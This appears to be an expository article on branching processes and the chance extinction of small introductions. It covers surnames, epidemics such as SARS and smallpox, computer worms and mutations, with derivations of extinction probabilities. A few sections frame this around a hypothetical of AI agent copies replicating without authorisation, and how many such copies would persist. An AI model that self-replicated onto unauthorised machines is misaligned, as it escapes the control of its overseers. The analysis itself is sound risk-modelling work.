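# Chance extinction of small introductions: from epidemics and invasions to escaped AI copies

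## Why growth on average does not guarantee that a few copies survive

A population that starts from a few individuals can die out by chance even when conditions favour its growth. Suppose that one copy of a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, arrives on a network. There is an even chance that somebody deletes it or wipes the machine before it reproduces. If it survives, it makes four copies and then stops. Each worm therefore makes two copies on average, so the population doubles on average in every generation. Yet half of all such arrivals end with the first worm. If the first worm does reproduce, there is still one chance in sixteen that all four copies disappear before reproducing, so after two generations about 53 per cent of the lines have died out.

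After two generations the average is four worms per arrival, as doubling requires, but all of those worms belong to the 47 per cent of lines that are still alive, which average between eight and nine each. Miller (2018), in *A primer on the use of probability generating functions*, calls it a common misconception that an epidemic must follow whenever each case causes, on average, more than one other. He also notes that an outbreak may, by chance, grow faster at first than the average predicts.

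Miller writes about infectious disease, but the same mathematics applies to invasive species, the early growth of a pathogen inside one host, and mutations that accumulate in precancerous cells. In each case, something starts in small numbers and can reproduce or die.

### The terms

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, such as a virus, a beetle, a worm, or an AI agent (a program in which an AI model carries out a task by acting on a computer) that can set up more agents like itself. An introduction is the arrival of a small number of copies, called founders, in an environment where none existed. The number of founders is *n*, so the worm above was an introduction with *n* = 1.

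The offspring distribution gives the probabilities that one copy makes 0, 1, 2 or more further copies in its lifetime. The worm has a probability of one half of making none and one half of making four. The mean of this distribution while hosts or resources are still plentiful is R0, which epidemiologists call the basic reproduction number, counting each person infected by another as a new copy. Two replicators with the same R0 can have very different chances of dying out early. A worm that always made exactly two copies would also have an R0 of 2, but it could not die out early.

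The removal rate is the rate at which copies stop reproducing, whether through death, recovery, isolation, a software patch or a takedown. If each copy reproduces at a steady rate *b* and is removed at a steady rate *d*, it lasts 1/*d* on average and R0 is *b*/*d*. With 0.3 copyings and 0.2 removals per copy per day, a copy lasts five days on average and R0 is 1.5.

What counts as a copy needs careful definition for software. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, a mathematical theory of agent populations, add a unit to the population only when another active system starts taking part and can help to add more. Moving or restarting a system adds nothing, and neither does copying a model's weights (the file of numbers it learned in training) if no new working agent results. Such a file is a little like a virus particle that infects nobody. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework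 in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication similarly, requiring the agent to deploy a complete, functional replica of itself on other machines without human supervision.

An introduction that dies out by chance after producing few copies is called a minor outbreak. One that grows until hosts, resources or countermeasures limit it is called a major outbreak. Modellers distinguish the two in different ways. *Reducing transmission in multiple settings is required to eliminate the risk*, a study of Ebola, describes two common methods. One is to simulate many outbreaks and count those that pass a chosen number of cases. The other is to calculate the chance that an idealised chain of cases never dies out.

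Establishment is the point, between the first copy and a major outbreak, at which there are enough copies that chance extinction is very unlikely. Hartfield and Alizon (2013), in *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology*, found that this number is often small, about 5 to 20 infected individuals, unless R0 is close to 1. By their rule for uniform hosts, the risk of extinction falls below 1 per cent at 7 infected people when R0 is 2, and at about 21 when R0 is 1.25.

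Two laboratory escapes of smallpox in Britain, which Hartfield and Alizon use as a case study, illustrate those numbers. In 1966 doctors did not recognise the disease until about the 45th case, and by then a full epidemic was under way. In 1978 the authorities quickly isolated the first patient and the one other person who had caught the virus, and it spread no further. Isolation ended the 1978 outbreak, so it is not a clear example of chance extinction. Clear examples are hard to find because outbreaks that end after a case or two often go unnoticed, so records of real outbreaks probably understate how often introductions fail.

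### One R0, two kinds of model

The simplest description of growth is a deterministic equation, in which the same starting point always leads to the same result. If *N* is the number of copies, then

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = (b-d)\,N, \qquad N(t) = N(0)\,e^{(b-d)t}.$$

When *b* exceeds *d*, or equivalently when R0 is above 1, *N* grows. With the rates given above, it doubles about every seven days from any starting value, even a hundredth of a copy. The model treats *N* as a continuous quantity, so *N* never reaches zero while it is growing. Real copies come in whole numbers, and a population of one falls to zero if that copy is lost.

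Crawley and Tanaka use an equation of this type for agents that work independently. They compare expected additions in each interval with expected losses, and the expected population grows if additions are larger. This expected population is a reasonable summary for thousands of agents, but for three agents it is the mean over many imagined introductions and does not determine what will happen to any one of them.

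A chance model uses the same two rates but applies them to one event at a time. With *b* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.2, the first event after a single copy is introduced is a copying with probability 0.6 or a removal with probability 0.4, so four introductions in ten end at the first event. Otherwise there are two copies, and the count keeps rising by one with probability 0.6 or falling by one with probability 0.4 until it reaches zero, where it stays, or grows so large that a return to zero is extremely unlikely. One removal is enough to reach zero from a single copy, but from twenty copies, removals must at some point outnumber copyings by twenty, even though each event is more likely to be a copying.

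*Stochastic epidemic models* (Britton, 2009) compares a deterministic model of an epidemic with one that includes chance. In the deterministic model, everyone in a community is susceptible, infected, or recovered and immune. If 1 per cent of the community is infected at the start and R0 is 1.5, the disease goes on to reach about 58 per cent. If R0 is 0.5, it reaches less than 1 per cent more. The threshold is R0 = 1, and chance plays no part on either side of it. Britton then simulated the chance version 10,000 times, again with R0 at 1.5, starting with one infected person in a community of 1,000. The outbreak stayed minor in 67.8 per cent of the runs, close to the two-thirds that theory predicts. The other runs clustered around 583 infections, nearly all within 100 of that figure.

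The deterministic equations correctly predicted the size of a major outbreak, but not that two in three introductions would fail to cause one. The mean outbreak across all 10,000 runs was roughly 190 people, though hardly any single run came near that size.

The gap between small and large outbreaks widens as R0 rises. In simulations by Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2020, *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?*) with an R0 of 2 and a population of 1,000, almost every outbreak infected either 1 to 20 people or 700 to 860.

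Deterministic models remain useful because chance matters much less once numbers are large. *Simulation applications to support teaching and research in epidemiological dynamics* identifies the start and end of an epidemic as exceptions, when the number infected is in single digits. According to *Mathematical epidemiology*, a history of the field, the classic deterministic theory that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927 has "serious shortcomings" at the start of an epidemic. The history points instead to the Galton–Watson process, in which each individual leaves a random number of offspring. It reports that this process did not appear in a book on epidemiology until 2000, long after mathematicians had worked it out.

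R0 alone therefore does not determine the chance that an introduction causes a major outbreak. Miller simulated outbreaks with two offspring distributions that both had an R0 of 2. In one, each case infected either nobody or exactly three others. In the other, the number followed the Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events. Major outbreaks infected the same proportion of people under both distributions, but the chance of a major outbreak differed.

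An early run of copies does not prove that R0 is above 1. When R0 is below 1, extinction is certain but may not be quick. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the mean outbreak size in that case as 1/(1 − R0), or 10 cases when R0 is 0.9. A chain of ten infections, or ten agents, may therefore come from a replicator that is certain to die out.

### What the simplest chance model assumes

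The chance models above are branching processes, which assume that copies reproduce independently, that all copies have the same offspring distribution, and that resources do not yet limit growth. These assumptions make it easy to calculate the chance of extinction, as the next section does, but real introductions violate all of them.

The fates of copies are not independent when copies help or hinder one another, or when one event affects many of them at once. Crawley and Tanaka built their theory around the first possibility. If agents pool their work, an attempt to add more agents becomes more likely to succeed as the population grows, so a group too small to sustain itself could become self-sustaining just by being larger, even if no single agent changed. They say their model does not establish whether any present population is near such a point. In biology, shared conditions are the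 more familiar problem. In *Nonlinear effects of noise on outbreaks of mosquito-borne diseases*, the deterministic version of the model gives a 100 per cent chance of a large outbreak once R0 passes 1.01. Adding randomness in individual infections, and in environmental conditions that affect the whole population, lowers that probability, and stronger environmental variation lowers it further.

Copies can share an offspring distribution without all doing equally well. Hartfield and Alizon recount that the first reported patient in Singapore's 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, infected at least 21 others, which is possible under a distribution with a long tail. The condition of a common distribution fails when the distribution itself changes systematically from one copy to another. From 22 March, Singapore put people who had been near patients under home quarantine and closed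 a market, so later cases were less likely to pass the virus on than earlier ones. Zika virus alternates between people and mosquitoes, which pass it on at different rates, so Thompson and colleagues needed a separate formula for it.

Resources stop being plentiful sooner than one might guess. Britton explains this with a version of the birthday problem, which asks how few people it takes before two are likely to share a birthday. As an outbreak grows, some contacts are wasted because they are with people who already have the disease. In a community of 1,000 with one founder, his approximation gives a chance of about 82 per cent that none of the first 20 contacts is wasted, and the chance falls quickly after that. The branching process is a good guide until the number of infections nears the square root of the population, about 32 here, but Britton advises trusting its predicted outbreak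 sizes only up to around 20. That is enough for most purposes, since a line that reaches that size has usually escaped early extinction.

In very small populations, growth on average may not be enough. Hartfield and Alizon calculate that R0 must exceed 1.34 among 100 hosts for an outbreak to reach the size at which they consider it established, compared with 1.06 among 10,000 hosts. Below those values, the disease runs short of people to infect while chance could still end the outbreak.

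### The question about AI agents

Suppose a few copies of an AI agent were running on machines they were not authorised to use. Would they persist by making new copies faster than shutdowns and exhausted budgets removed old ones, or would they soon die out?

Whether agents could get onto such machines is a separate question that depends on their skills and the defences around them. A successful escape provides the first copies but does not determine whether their descendants survive.

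How much harm a population does is also separate from how long it survives, since an agent could do damage in an afternoon and a population that lasted for months might do little. Thompson and colleagues made the same distinction for epidemics. In their simulations of 1,000 people with an R0 of 2, a single case had an even chance of starting a major outbreak, but the probability that such an outbreak would ever fill 250 hospital beds at once was zero.

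## The probability that a line of copies dies out

In the simulations by Thompson and colleagues, a major outbreak had an even chance of occurring. This follows from an equation that dates from the nineteenth century, when several people tried to explain why so many family names disappear from growing populations.

### The problem of family names

In 1842 the English writer Thomas Doubleday claimed that wealthy families were more likely than poor ones to die out, and some people in France agreed. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé, a French inspector of finances who also worked on probability, thought that chance alone would end many families. He counted only men, because sons passed on the family name, and assumed that every man had the same probabilities of having 0, 1, 2 or more sons who reached adulthood.

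Bienaymé's short 1845 note, *De la loi de multiplication et de la durée des familles*, separated the cases by the average number of sons per man. If the average is below one, the family name dies out. If it is exactly one, the name still dies out, but more slowly. For example, if each man is equally likely to leave two sons or none, about five families in a hundred remain after 35 generations, or eleven or twelve centuries. If the average is above one, the probability that the name has died out rises towards a limit that is below one and is a root of an algebraic equation.

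Bienaymé's note contained no proof. According to *Bienaymé et l'extinction des familles (1845)* (2024), his friend Antoine-Augustin Cournot published the derivation in an 1847 book, but scholars overlooked the note until the 1970s and Cournot's pages for about twenty years after that. Others therefore had to solve the problem again.

Francis Galton, an English scientist who studied heredity, wanted to know how many families die out by chance. *On the Probability of the Extinction of Families* (1874), which he wrote with Henry William Watson, explains that until this is known, the loss of old surnames is no evidence that the families who bore them had become less fertile. Galton had tried to follow 10,000 imaginary people by hand, but gave up because the work became "intolerably tedious". In 1873 he put the problem to the readers of the *Educational Times*, received one wrong answer, and turned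 to his friend Watson, a clergyman and mathematician.

Watson found the right method for calculating the proportion of surnames that die out. In one of his examples, a man has at most five sons and 1.25 on average, and 23.7 per cent of men have none. Watson calculated that the proportion of extinct names would rise from 0.237 after the first generation to 0.533 after the tenth. He wrongly concluded that it must eventually reach 1, so that every name would vanish while the male population grew without limit. Watson and Galton thought this obvious, since "a surname once lost can never be recovered" and every generation brings a further chance of loss.

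The added chance of extinction in each generation is smaller than in the one before, so these chances need not add up to certainty. In Watson's figures, 109 names in a thousand disappear in the second generation, 27 in the fifth and 6 in the tenth. All later generations remove only about 20 more, and the true limit of the extinction probability is about 0.55. Watson knew that the limit had to solve a certain equation and that 1 is a solution, but he missed the smaller solution. *Bienaymé et l'extinction des familles (1845)* suggests that he may have made a slip in copying from one line to the next.

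The mistake stood for more than fifty years. In *Some Notes on the History of Branching Processes, from my Perspective*, Jagers finds it strange that two such able men believed their conclusion, and even stranger that the correction took so long when Bienaymé had already published the right answer. Jagers credits the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane with getting the answer basically right between the wars. The Danish telephone engineer A. K. Erlang raised the question again in 1929, and his compatriot Johan Frederik Steffensen worked out the complete solution, as Bacaër relates in *Erlang and Steffensen on the extinction problem (1929–1933)*.

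### The equation for q

Let *p*ₖ be the probability that a copy makes *k* further copies. The probability generating function puts the whole offspring distribution into one expression:

$$G(x) = p_0 + p_1x + p_2x^2 + p_3x^3 + \cdots$$

Suppose each of a copy's offspring independently has probability *x* of some fate. If there are *k* offspring, they all meet that fate with probability *x*ᵏ, so *G*(*x*) is the probability that all the offspring meet it when their number is random. A copy with no offspring is counted as satisfying this condition. Three facts about *G* are useful below. *G*(0) is *p*₀, *G*(1) is 1 because the probabilities add up to 1, and the slope of *G* at *x* = 1 is *p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + ⋯, which is R0.

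A line of copies dies out if, and only if, the line started by each of the founder's offspring dies out. The offspring have the same prospects as the founder, so each of their lines dies out with the same probability *q*. Therefore

$$q = G(q).$$

The worm in the previous section made either no copies or four, with equal probability. Its generating function is *G*(*x*) = ½ + ½*x*⁴, and the equation *q* = ½ + ½*q*⁴ has two solutions from 0 to 1, about 0.544 and exactly 1. The equation alone does not determine which is the probability of extinction.

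Counting generation by generation settles it. Let *x*₉ be the probability that the line has died out within *g* generations, with *x*₀ = 0 because the founder is there at the start. A line dies out within *g* generations exactly when the line of each offspring dies out within *g* − 1, so

$$x_g = G(x_{g-1}).$$

For the worm, this gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.531, 0.540, 0.542 and 0.543 for the first five generations. These probabilities never fall, because an extinct line stays extinct, and they cannot exceed 1, so they approach a limit, which is *q*.

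Steffensen's argument that *q* is always the smallest root starts with any solution *r* of *r* = *G*(*r*) between 0 and 1. The coefficients of *G* are probabilities, so *G*(*x*) never decreases as *x* increases from 0 to 1. The sequence starts at 0, which is no greater than *r*, so *x*₁ = *G*(0) is no greater than *G*(*r*) = *r*. By the same reasoning, *x*₂ = *G*(*x*₁) is no greater than *r*, and neither is any later term. Since this holds for every root, the sequence never exceeds any of them, and its limit, *q*, is the smallest root. Watson's proportions could not have reached 1 because there was a root at 0.55.

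The remaining question is when a root below 1 exists. Steffensen subtracted both sides of *q* = *G*(*q*) from 1, which gives

$$1-q = p_1(1-q) + p_2(1-q^2) + p_3(1-q^3) + \cdots$$

If *q* is less than 1, both sides can be divided by 1 − *q*:

$$1 = p_1 + p_2(1+q) + p_3(1+q+q^2) + \cdots$$

The right-hand side equals 1 − *p*₀ when *q* is 0 and grows with *q* until it reaches R0 when *q* is 1. If R0 is greater than 1, the right-hand side passes through 1 exactly once, so there is exactly one root below 1 and the line has a chance of surviving for ever. If R0 is 1 or less, the right-hand side stays below 1 for every *q* less than 1, so the only root left is 1 and extinction is certain. The trivial exception is a replicator in which every copy makes exactly one other, so the line neither grows nor ends.

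When R0 is below 1, a line must die out because the expected number of copies shrinks towards zero. A line must also die out when R0 = 1, although the expected number stays at one copy for ever. The expected number stays at one because the few surviving lines become large enough to balance the dead ones. Miller gives the average size of the lines that survive to generation *g* as R0ᵍ/(1 − *x*<sub>g</sub>). In Bienaymé's example, the five families in a hundred that last 35 generations must therefore average about 20 men each. Surviving lines become rarer as the generations pass, and eventually none remain.

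### An R0 of 2, worked twice

Suppose that each copy makes a Poisson-distributed number of others, as when it has many independent and individually unlikely opportunities to reproduce. Then *p*ₖ is e^(−R0) R0ᵏ/*k*!, and summing the series gives

$$G(x) = e^{-R_0(1-x)}.$$

With R0 = 2, the equation *q* = e^(−2(1−*q*)) has no simple algebraic solution, but iterating from *q* = 0 converges quickly. The first value is e⁻², or 0.135, which is the probability that the founder makes no copies. The next is e^(−2 × 0.865), or 0.177. The sequence settles at about 0.203, so about one introduction in five fails.

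Under the constant rates *b* and *d* of the previous section, each event in the life of a copy is a reproduction with probability R0/(1 + R0) and a removal with probability 1/(1 + R0). The number of reproductions before the removal follows a geometric distribution, in which each further copy multiplies the probability by the same factor:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1+R_0}\left(\frac{R_0}{1+R_0}\right)^k, \qquad G(x) = \frac{1}{1+R_0(1-x)}.$$

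Setting *x* = *G*(*x*) and clearing the fraction gives R0*x*² − (1 + R0)*x* + 1 = 0, which factorises as (*x* − 1)(R0*x* − 1) = 0. The roots are 1 and 1/R0. When R0 is above 1, therefore,

$$q = \frac{1}{R_0}.$$

Half of all introductions die out when R0 is 2, as Thompson and colleagues found, and two-thirds die out when R0 is 1.5, as in Britton's simulations.

The table gives the probability that a line has died out by the end of each of the first five generations, for three replicators with an R0 of 2.

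| Generations | Poisson offspring | Constant rates (geometric offspring) | The worm (none or four) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.429 | 0.531 |
| 3 | 0.193 | 0.467 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.199 | 0.484 | 0.542 |
| 5 | 0.202 | 0.492 | 0.543 |
| Eventually (*q*) | 0.203 | 0.500 | 0.544 |

A small introduction is more likely to die out under constant rates than with Poisson offspring, because lifetimes vary. Many copies stop early and leave none, while a few last a long time and leave many. With an R0 of 2, a third of copies make no others under constant rates, compared with 13.5 per cent under the Poisson distribution. Extinction can be even more likely in real populations. Jagers gives an extinction probability of 0.75 with a mean of 2 as realistic for human males in historic times. A later section covers the negative binomial distribution, which allows this unevenness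 to vary while R0 stays fixed.

Most of the extinctions in the table happen very early, and a line that survives its first generations is much less likely to die out than a new one. With constant rates and an R0 of 2, the chance of eventual extinction halves with each generation the line survives. It is 1 in 2 for a new line, 1 in 4 for a line still alive after one generation, 1 in 8 after two, and 1 in 16 after three.

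### More than one founder

If *n* founders start independent lines, the whole introduction fails only if every line fails, and the probability of that is

$$q^n.$$

This assumes that the founders' fates are independent. A later section considers identical copies, whose fates may not be. With constant rates and an R0 of 2, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent for one founder, 25 per cent for two, and 3 per cent for five. Seven founders are needed to bring it below 1 per cent. In general, the number needed is the first whole number above ln 100/ln(1/*q*), where ln is the natural logarithm.

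| R0 | *q*, constant rates | Copies needed for a risk below 1% | *q*, Poisson offspring | Copies needed for a risk below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.909 | 49 | 0.824 | 24 |
| 1.25 | 0.800 | 21 | 0.629 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.667 | 12 | 0.417 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 7 | 0.203 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 5 | 0.060 | 2 |

The same numbers apply to a line that began with one founder and has grown. If rates are constant, a copy's chance of founding a lasting line does not depend on its age, so seven copies alive today have the same chance of dying out whether they arrived together or descend from a single arrival. Hartfield and Alizon could therefore use the rule to judge when an outbreak has become established. With Poisson offspring, the figures are for new copies that have not yet reproduced.

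The table also shows that the number of copies a population needs to establish itself grows quickly as R0 approaches 1. A replicator with an R0 of 3 is fairly safe from extinction once it has a handful of copies, but one with an R0 of 1.1 can reach 20 copies under constant rates and still have about a 15 per cent chance of dying out. Someone who saw 20 copies would therefore need an estimate of R0 to judge whether the population had established itself.

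The founder may also differ from its descendants. In *Respondent-driven sampling and an unusual epidemic*, Malmros, Liljeros and Britton (2014) encountered this problem in a method for surveying hidden populations, such as people who inject drugs. Researchers give the first participants a few coupons to pass to acquaintances, who join the survey and receive coupons of their own. Recruitment then spreads like an infection and can likewise stop by chance. In a review they cite, 43 per cent of the surveys with available data had to bring in additional starting participants.

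In this model, a later recruit has one fewer acquaintance to approach than a founder with the same number of contacts, because one of those contacts is its recruiter. Founders and later recruits therefore need separate calculations. The usual equation gives the extinction probability *q* for a line started by a later recruit. Putting *q* into the founder's generating function gives the extinction probability for a line started by a founder. Raising that result to the power of the number of founders gives the probability that the whole introduction dies out.

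Where the first worm arrives can greatly change the chance that its line dies out. Suppose it arrives on a neglected machine where it is certain to make its four copies, while all later worms have the usual even chance of being deleted. The introduction then fails only if all four copies' lines die out, which has a probability of 0.544⁴, or about 9 per cent. If the first worm faced the same risk as the others, the probability would be about 54 per cent. R0 is the same in both cases because it describes the later worms.

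### Just above the threshold

When R0 is only slightly above 1, *q* is close to 1 and a simple formula for the probability of survival replaces the equation. Write ε for 1 − *q*, the chance that a single founder's line survives. For small ε, the first terms of the expansion of *G* around 1 are

$$G(1-\varepsilon) \approx 1 - R_0\,\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}G''(1)\,\varepsilon^2,$$

where *G*″(1) is the average of *k*(*k* − 1) over the offspring distribution. Since *G*(1 − ε) must equal 1 − ε, the terms can be rearranged to give ε ≈ 2(R0 − 1)/*G*″(1). The average of *k*(*k* − 1) equals the variance plus R0(R0 − 1), and the second part is negligible when R0 is near 1. The result is

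$$1-q \approx \frac{2(R_0-1)}{\text{variance of offspring}}.$$

In this formula, the chance of survival is proportional to the excess of R0 over 1 and inversely proportional to the variance. At an R0 of 1.1 the formula gives 18 per cent for Poisson offspring (the exact value is 17.6) and 8.7 per cent for constant rates (the exact value is 9.1). It is unreliable far from the threshold: at an R0 of 2 it gives 100 per cent for Poisson offspring instead of 80, and 33 per cent for constant rates instead of 50.

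Population geneticists know a special case of the formula as Haldane's "2*s*". It gives the chance that a new beneficial mutation survives after appearing in one individual of a large, stable population. Carriers of the ordinary gene each leave one copy of it on average, and carriers of the mutation leave 1 + *s*, where *s* is the selective advantage. While the mutation is rare, its copies form a branching process with R0 = 1 + *s*. If the offspring distribution is Poisson, the variance is close to 1, and the chance that the mutation escapes early loss is about 2*s*. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage therefore has about a 2 per cent chance of surviving.

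When R0 is only slightly above 1, the formula gives the number of founding copies needed to bring the risk of extinction below 1 per cent as roughly 2.3 times the variance divided by R0 − 1. Halving R0 − 1 therefore doubles the number required.

### Small outbreaks and large ones

All of this assumes an unlimited supply of hosts, but it carries over to real populations because a line usually dies out or takes hold before a shortage matters. Montagnon (2018), in *A stochastic SIR model on a graph with epidemiological and population dynamics*, proved that when disease spreads through a network of cattle farms, the number of infected animals matches the branching process exactly over any fixed period if the herds are large enough.

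The statistician Peter Whittle had given a usable bound in 1955, in what is now called his threshold theorem. Suppose that *n* infected people enter a large population in which infection and recovery happen at constant rates, and ask how likely it is that the outbreak never infects more than a fraction *i* of the others. As long as the outbreak stays below that size, at least a fraction 1 − *i* of the population remains susceptible. The average number of infections per case therefore lies somewhere between R0(1 − *i*) and R0. Whittle compared the epidemic with two branching processes that have those two reproduction numbers, and so found that the probability of a small outbreak lies between

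$$\left(\frac{1}{R_0}\right)^n \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\frac{1}{R_0(1-i)}\right)^n,$$

provided that R0(1 − *i*) is above 1. With an R0 of 2, one founder and a limit of 5 per cent of the population, the probability is between 0.50 and 0.53. If R0 is 1 or less, the theorem makes a small outbreak practically certain.

Final sizes therefore have two peaks when R0 is well above 1, one for minor outbreaks, which make up a proportion *q*ⁿ of all introductions, and one for major outbreaks. Miller ran 500,000 simulations for each combination of offspring distribution, R0 and population size (100 or 1,000). The sizes of the minor outbreaks were practically the same in both populations, since those outbreaks ended before the number of hosts could affect them. The major outbreaks grew in proportion to the population.

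At an R0 of 2, the smaller root of *q* = *G*(*q*) is 0.20 for the Poisson distribution and 0.37 for the distribution in which each case infects either nobody or three others. The simulated shares of minor outbreaks closely matched these roots. For both distributions, the upper peak in outbreak size was at about 80 per cent of the population.

Malmros and colleagues use a method that explains why the upper peak does not move. They start with an arbitrary person and trace backwards, first to everyone who would infect that person if they themselves caught the disease, then to everyone who would infect those people, and so on. The person catches the disease in a major outbreak if this backward line grows large. When cases choose their contacts at random, the number of people who would infect a given person is Poisson with mean R0, whatever the distribution of infections per case. The proportion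 infected in a major outbreak is therefore the survival probability of a Poisson branching process, which is 1 − 0.203, or 79.7 per cent, when R0 is 2, and 58 per cent when R0 is 1.5, as in Britton's example.

Few outbreaks have a final size between the peaks. Once an outbreak has several dozen current cases, it is very unlikely to die out by chance while hosts are plentiful. By the time a shortage of hosts has brought the average number of new infections per case below one, so many people are infected that the total number of cases keeps growing for a while before the outbreak ends.

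Minor outbreaks are small because dying out goes with having few offspring. Take a copy in a line that eventually dies out. The probability that a copy makes *k* others and that all their lines fail is *p*ₖ*q*ᵏ. Dividing by *q*, the overall probability of failure, gives the offspring distribution among copies in failed lines, which is *p*ₖ*q*ᵏ⁻¹. Its mean is *G*′(*q*), the slope of *G* at *q*, and this is always below 1 when R0 is above 1. Each generation of a failed line is on average *G*′(*q*) times the size of the one before, so the expected total, including the founder, is

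$$1 + G'(q) + G'(q)^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-G'(q)}.$$

When R0 is 2 and offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, *G*′(*q*) = R0*q* ≈ 0.41, and a line that dies out has about 1.7 copies on average, including the founder. With constant rates, *G*′(*q*) = 1/R0 = 0.5, and the average is 2. In both cases, most failed introductions consist of a founder that never reproduced.

Miller also gives the probability of every exact outbreak size. An outbreak that ends with exactly *j* cases includes *j* − 1 infections, because every case except the first caught the disease from another. The probability of that size is the probability that *j* numbers drawn from the offspring distribution add up to *j* − 1, divided by *j*, because only one in *j* of the ways of reaching that total corresponds to a possible chain of infection. For two cases, for instance, the numbers could be 1 and 0 or 0 and 1,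 but a first case that infects nobody cannot be followed by a second. With Poisson offspring and an R0 of 2, 67 per cent of minor outbreaks have one case, 18 per cent have two and 7 per cent have three. With constant rates, the figures are 67, 15 and 7 per cent.

Lines that die out tend to be larger when R0 is closer to 1. If rates are constant, their mean total size is R0/(R0 − 1), which is 3 copies at an R0 of 1.5 and 11 at 1.1. The two peaks in outbreak size also become harder to tell apart, especially in a small population, where an outbreak of 30 or 40 cases might belong to either.

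The sizes of failed outbreaks can also mislead anyone trying to estimate R0 from them. Under constant rates, a line with an R0 of 2 that dies out has the same distribution of sizes as a line with an R0 of 0.5, which is certain to die out. Nobody could tell the two apart from records that contained only failures and omitted the total number of introductions. Miller lists Nipah virus, H5N1 avian influenza and, before 2013, Ebola as diseases with several small outbreaks and no large epidemic in recent years, and shows how to estimate R0 from such outbreaks. The evidence that R0 is low comes largely from the absence of a major outbreak among the cases observed. Under constant rates, ten independent single introductions with an R0 of 2 would all fail only about once in a thousand trials.

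## How uneven reproduction raises the chance of dying out

The three replicators compared in the last section all had an R0 of 2, but their extinction probabilities were 0.20, 0.50 and 0.54. If one copy in a hundred makes 200 others and the rest make none, the mean is still two, but more than 99 per cent of single introductions die out. An R0 of 2 is therefore compatible with almost any extinction probability *q*, depending on how evenly the copies reproduce.

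### Lifetimes and copying rates

When all copies have identical prospects, the number of new copies each one makes varies only by chance, and the Poisson distribution describes that variation. Differences in the copies' prospects add to it. A computer worm's prospects depend mostly on how long it runs before somebody removes it and how fast it copies itself until then. Multiplying the two gives the average number of copies that a worm with those prospects would make. Epidemiologists call this average the individual reproductive number, ν (nu). R0 is the average of ν over all copies.

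With an R0 of 2, *q* is 0.20 if ν is the same for every worm and 0.50 if lifetimes vary as they do under a constant removal rate. It is also 0.50 if lifetimes are equal and copying rates vary in the same pattern, because *q* depends only on the product of each worm's copying rate and lifetime. If both vary in that pattern, independently of each other, *q* rises to about 0.68.

The two kinds of variation combine by a simple rule. Let *C*² be the variance of a quantity divided by the square of its mean. If lifetime and rate are independent, then

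$$1 + C^2_{\nu} = \left(1 + C^2_{\text{lifetime}}\right)\left(1 + C^2_{\text{rate}}\right).$$

A constant removal rate gives lifetimes a *C*² of 1. If copying rates also have a *C*² of 1, *C*² for ν is 3, which is more than the sum of the two because each source of variation magnifies the other. This rule fails if lifetime and rate are linked. A neglected machine might let a worm run longer and copy itself faster, which would make reproduction even more uneven. If fast copying attracted attention and led to earlier removal, the shorter lifetime would partly offset the faster copying.

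Britton and Lindenstrand (2018) found in *Epidemic modelling* that when R0 is 3, replacing a fixed infectious period with one that varies as it would under a constant recovery rate lowers the chance of a major outbreak about three-quarters as much as halving R0 does. The delay before a person becomes infectious does not affect this chance, however much it varies, because it changes when people infect others and not how many they infect.

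### The dispersion parameter

Few outbreaks yield separate measurements of lifetimes and rates, so epidemiologists usually describe the combined unevenness with one number. *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues, 2005) introduced the method that most later work uses. In this method, ν varies between individuals according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, with a mean of R0 and a shape set by the dispersion parameter *k*. The *C*² of ν is 1/*k*, so a small *k* means that a few individuals have a very high ν and most have a ν near zero.

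Each individual then infects a Poisson-distributed number of others with mean ν. Averaging over all individuals gives the negative binomial distribution, whose generating function is

$$G(x) = \left(1 + \frac{R_0(1-x)}{k}\right)^{-k}.$$

The variance of the number of offspring is R0 + R0²/*k*. The first term is the Poisson variation that would exist even among identical copies, and the second comes from differences between copies. As *k* grows, these differences shrink and the distribution approaches a Poisson. *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* points out that when *k* is 1, the distribution is geometric, as it is when rates are constant.

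The extinction probability is again the smallest root of *q* = *G*(*q*), so

$$q = \left(1 + \frac{R_0(1-q)}{k}\right)^{-k}.$$

With an R0 of 2 and a *k* of 0.1, the right-hand side is (1 + 20(1 − *q*)) to the power −0.1. At *q* = 0 this is 21 to the power −0.1, or 0.738, so nearly three copies in four make no others. Putting each result back in for *q* gives 0.833, 0.863 and 0.877, and the values settle at 0.890. The table gives the results for four degrees of unevenness, all with an R0 of 2 and founders whose lines survive or die out independently.

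| *k* | Copies that make no others | *q* for one founder | Chance that five founders all fail | Founders needed for a risk below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (Poisson) | 14% | 0.20 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.50 | 3% | 7 |
| 0.16 | 66% | 0.84 | 41% | 26 |
| 0.1 | 74% | 0.89 | 56% | 40 |

Five founders are almost certain to establish themselves if offspring numbers are Poisson-distributed, but they fail more than half the time if *k* is 0.1. The effects of uneven reproduction and a low R0 compound. At an R0 of 1.1, the number of founders required rises from 49 with constant rates to nearly 180 with a *k* of 0.16.

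Using the negative binomial distribution also means assuming that each copy's ν is independent of its parent's. This is a reasonable approximation when unevenness comes from accidents of time and place, but a worse one when successful copies tend to put their offspring in equally favourable positions. Such inherited advantages matter for one of the SARS-CoV-2 simulations below.

### Rarer but more explosive outbreaks

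Superspreading occurs when one infected person infects unusually many others. It drew wide attention during the 2003 SARS epidemic, and Lloyd-Smith and colleagues examined whether it was peculiar to that disease. They fitted their model to contact-tracing data, which record who infected whom, for SARS and seven other directly transmitted diseases. Infectiousness was often highly skewed, with an estimated *k* of 0.16 for SARS.

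With an R0 of 2 and a *k* of 0.16, between 1 and 2 per cent of cases would infect 21 or more people, as the first reported patient in Singapore did. If the number of people each case infected followed a Poisson distribution with the same mean, a case like that would practically never occur.

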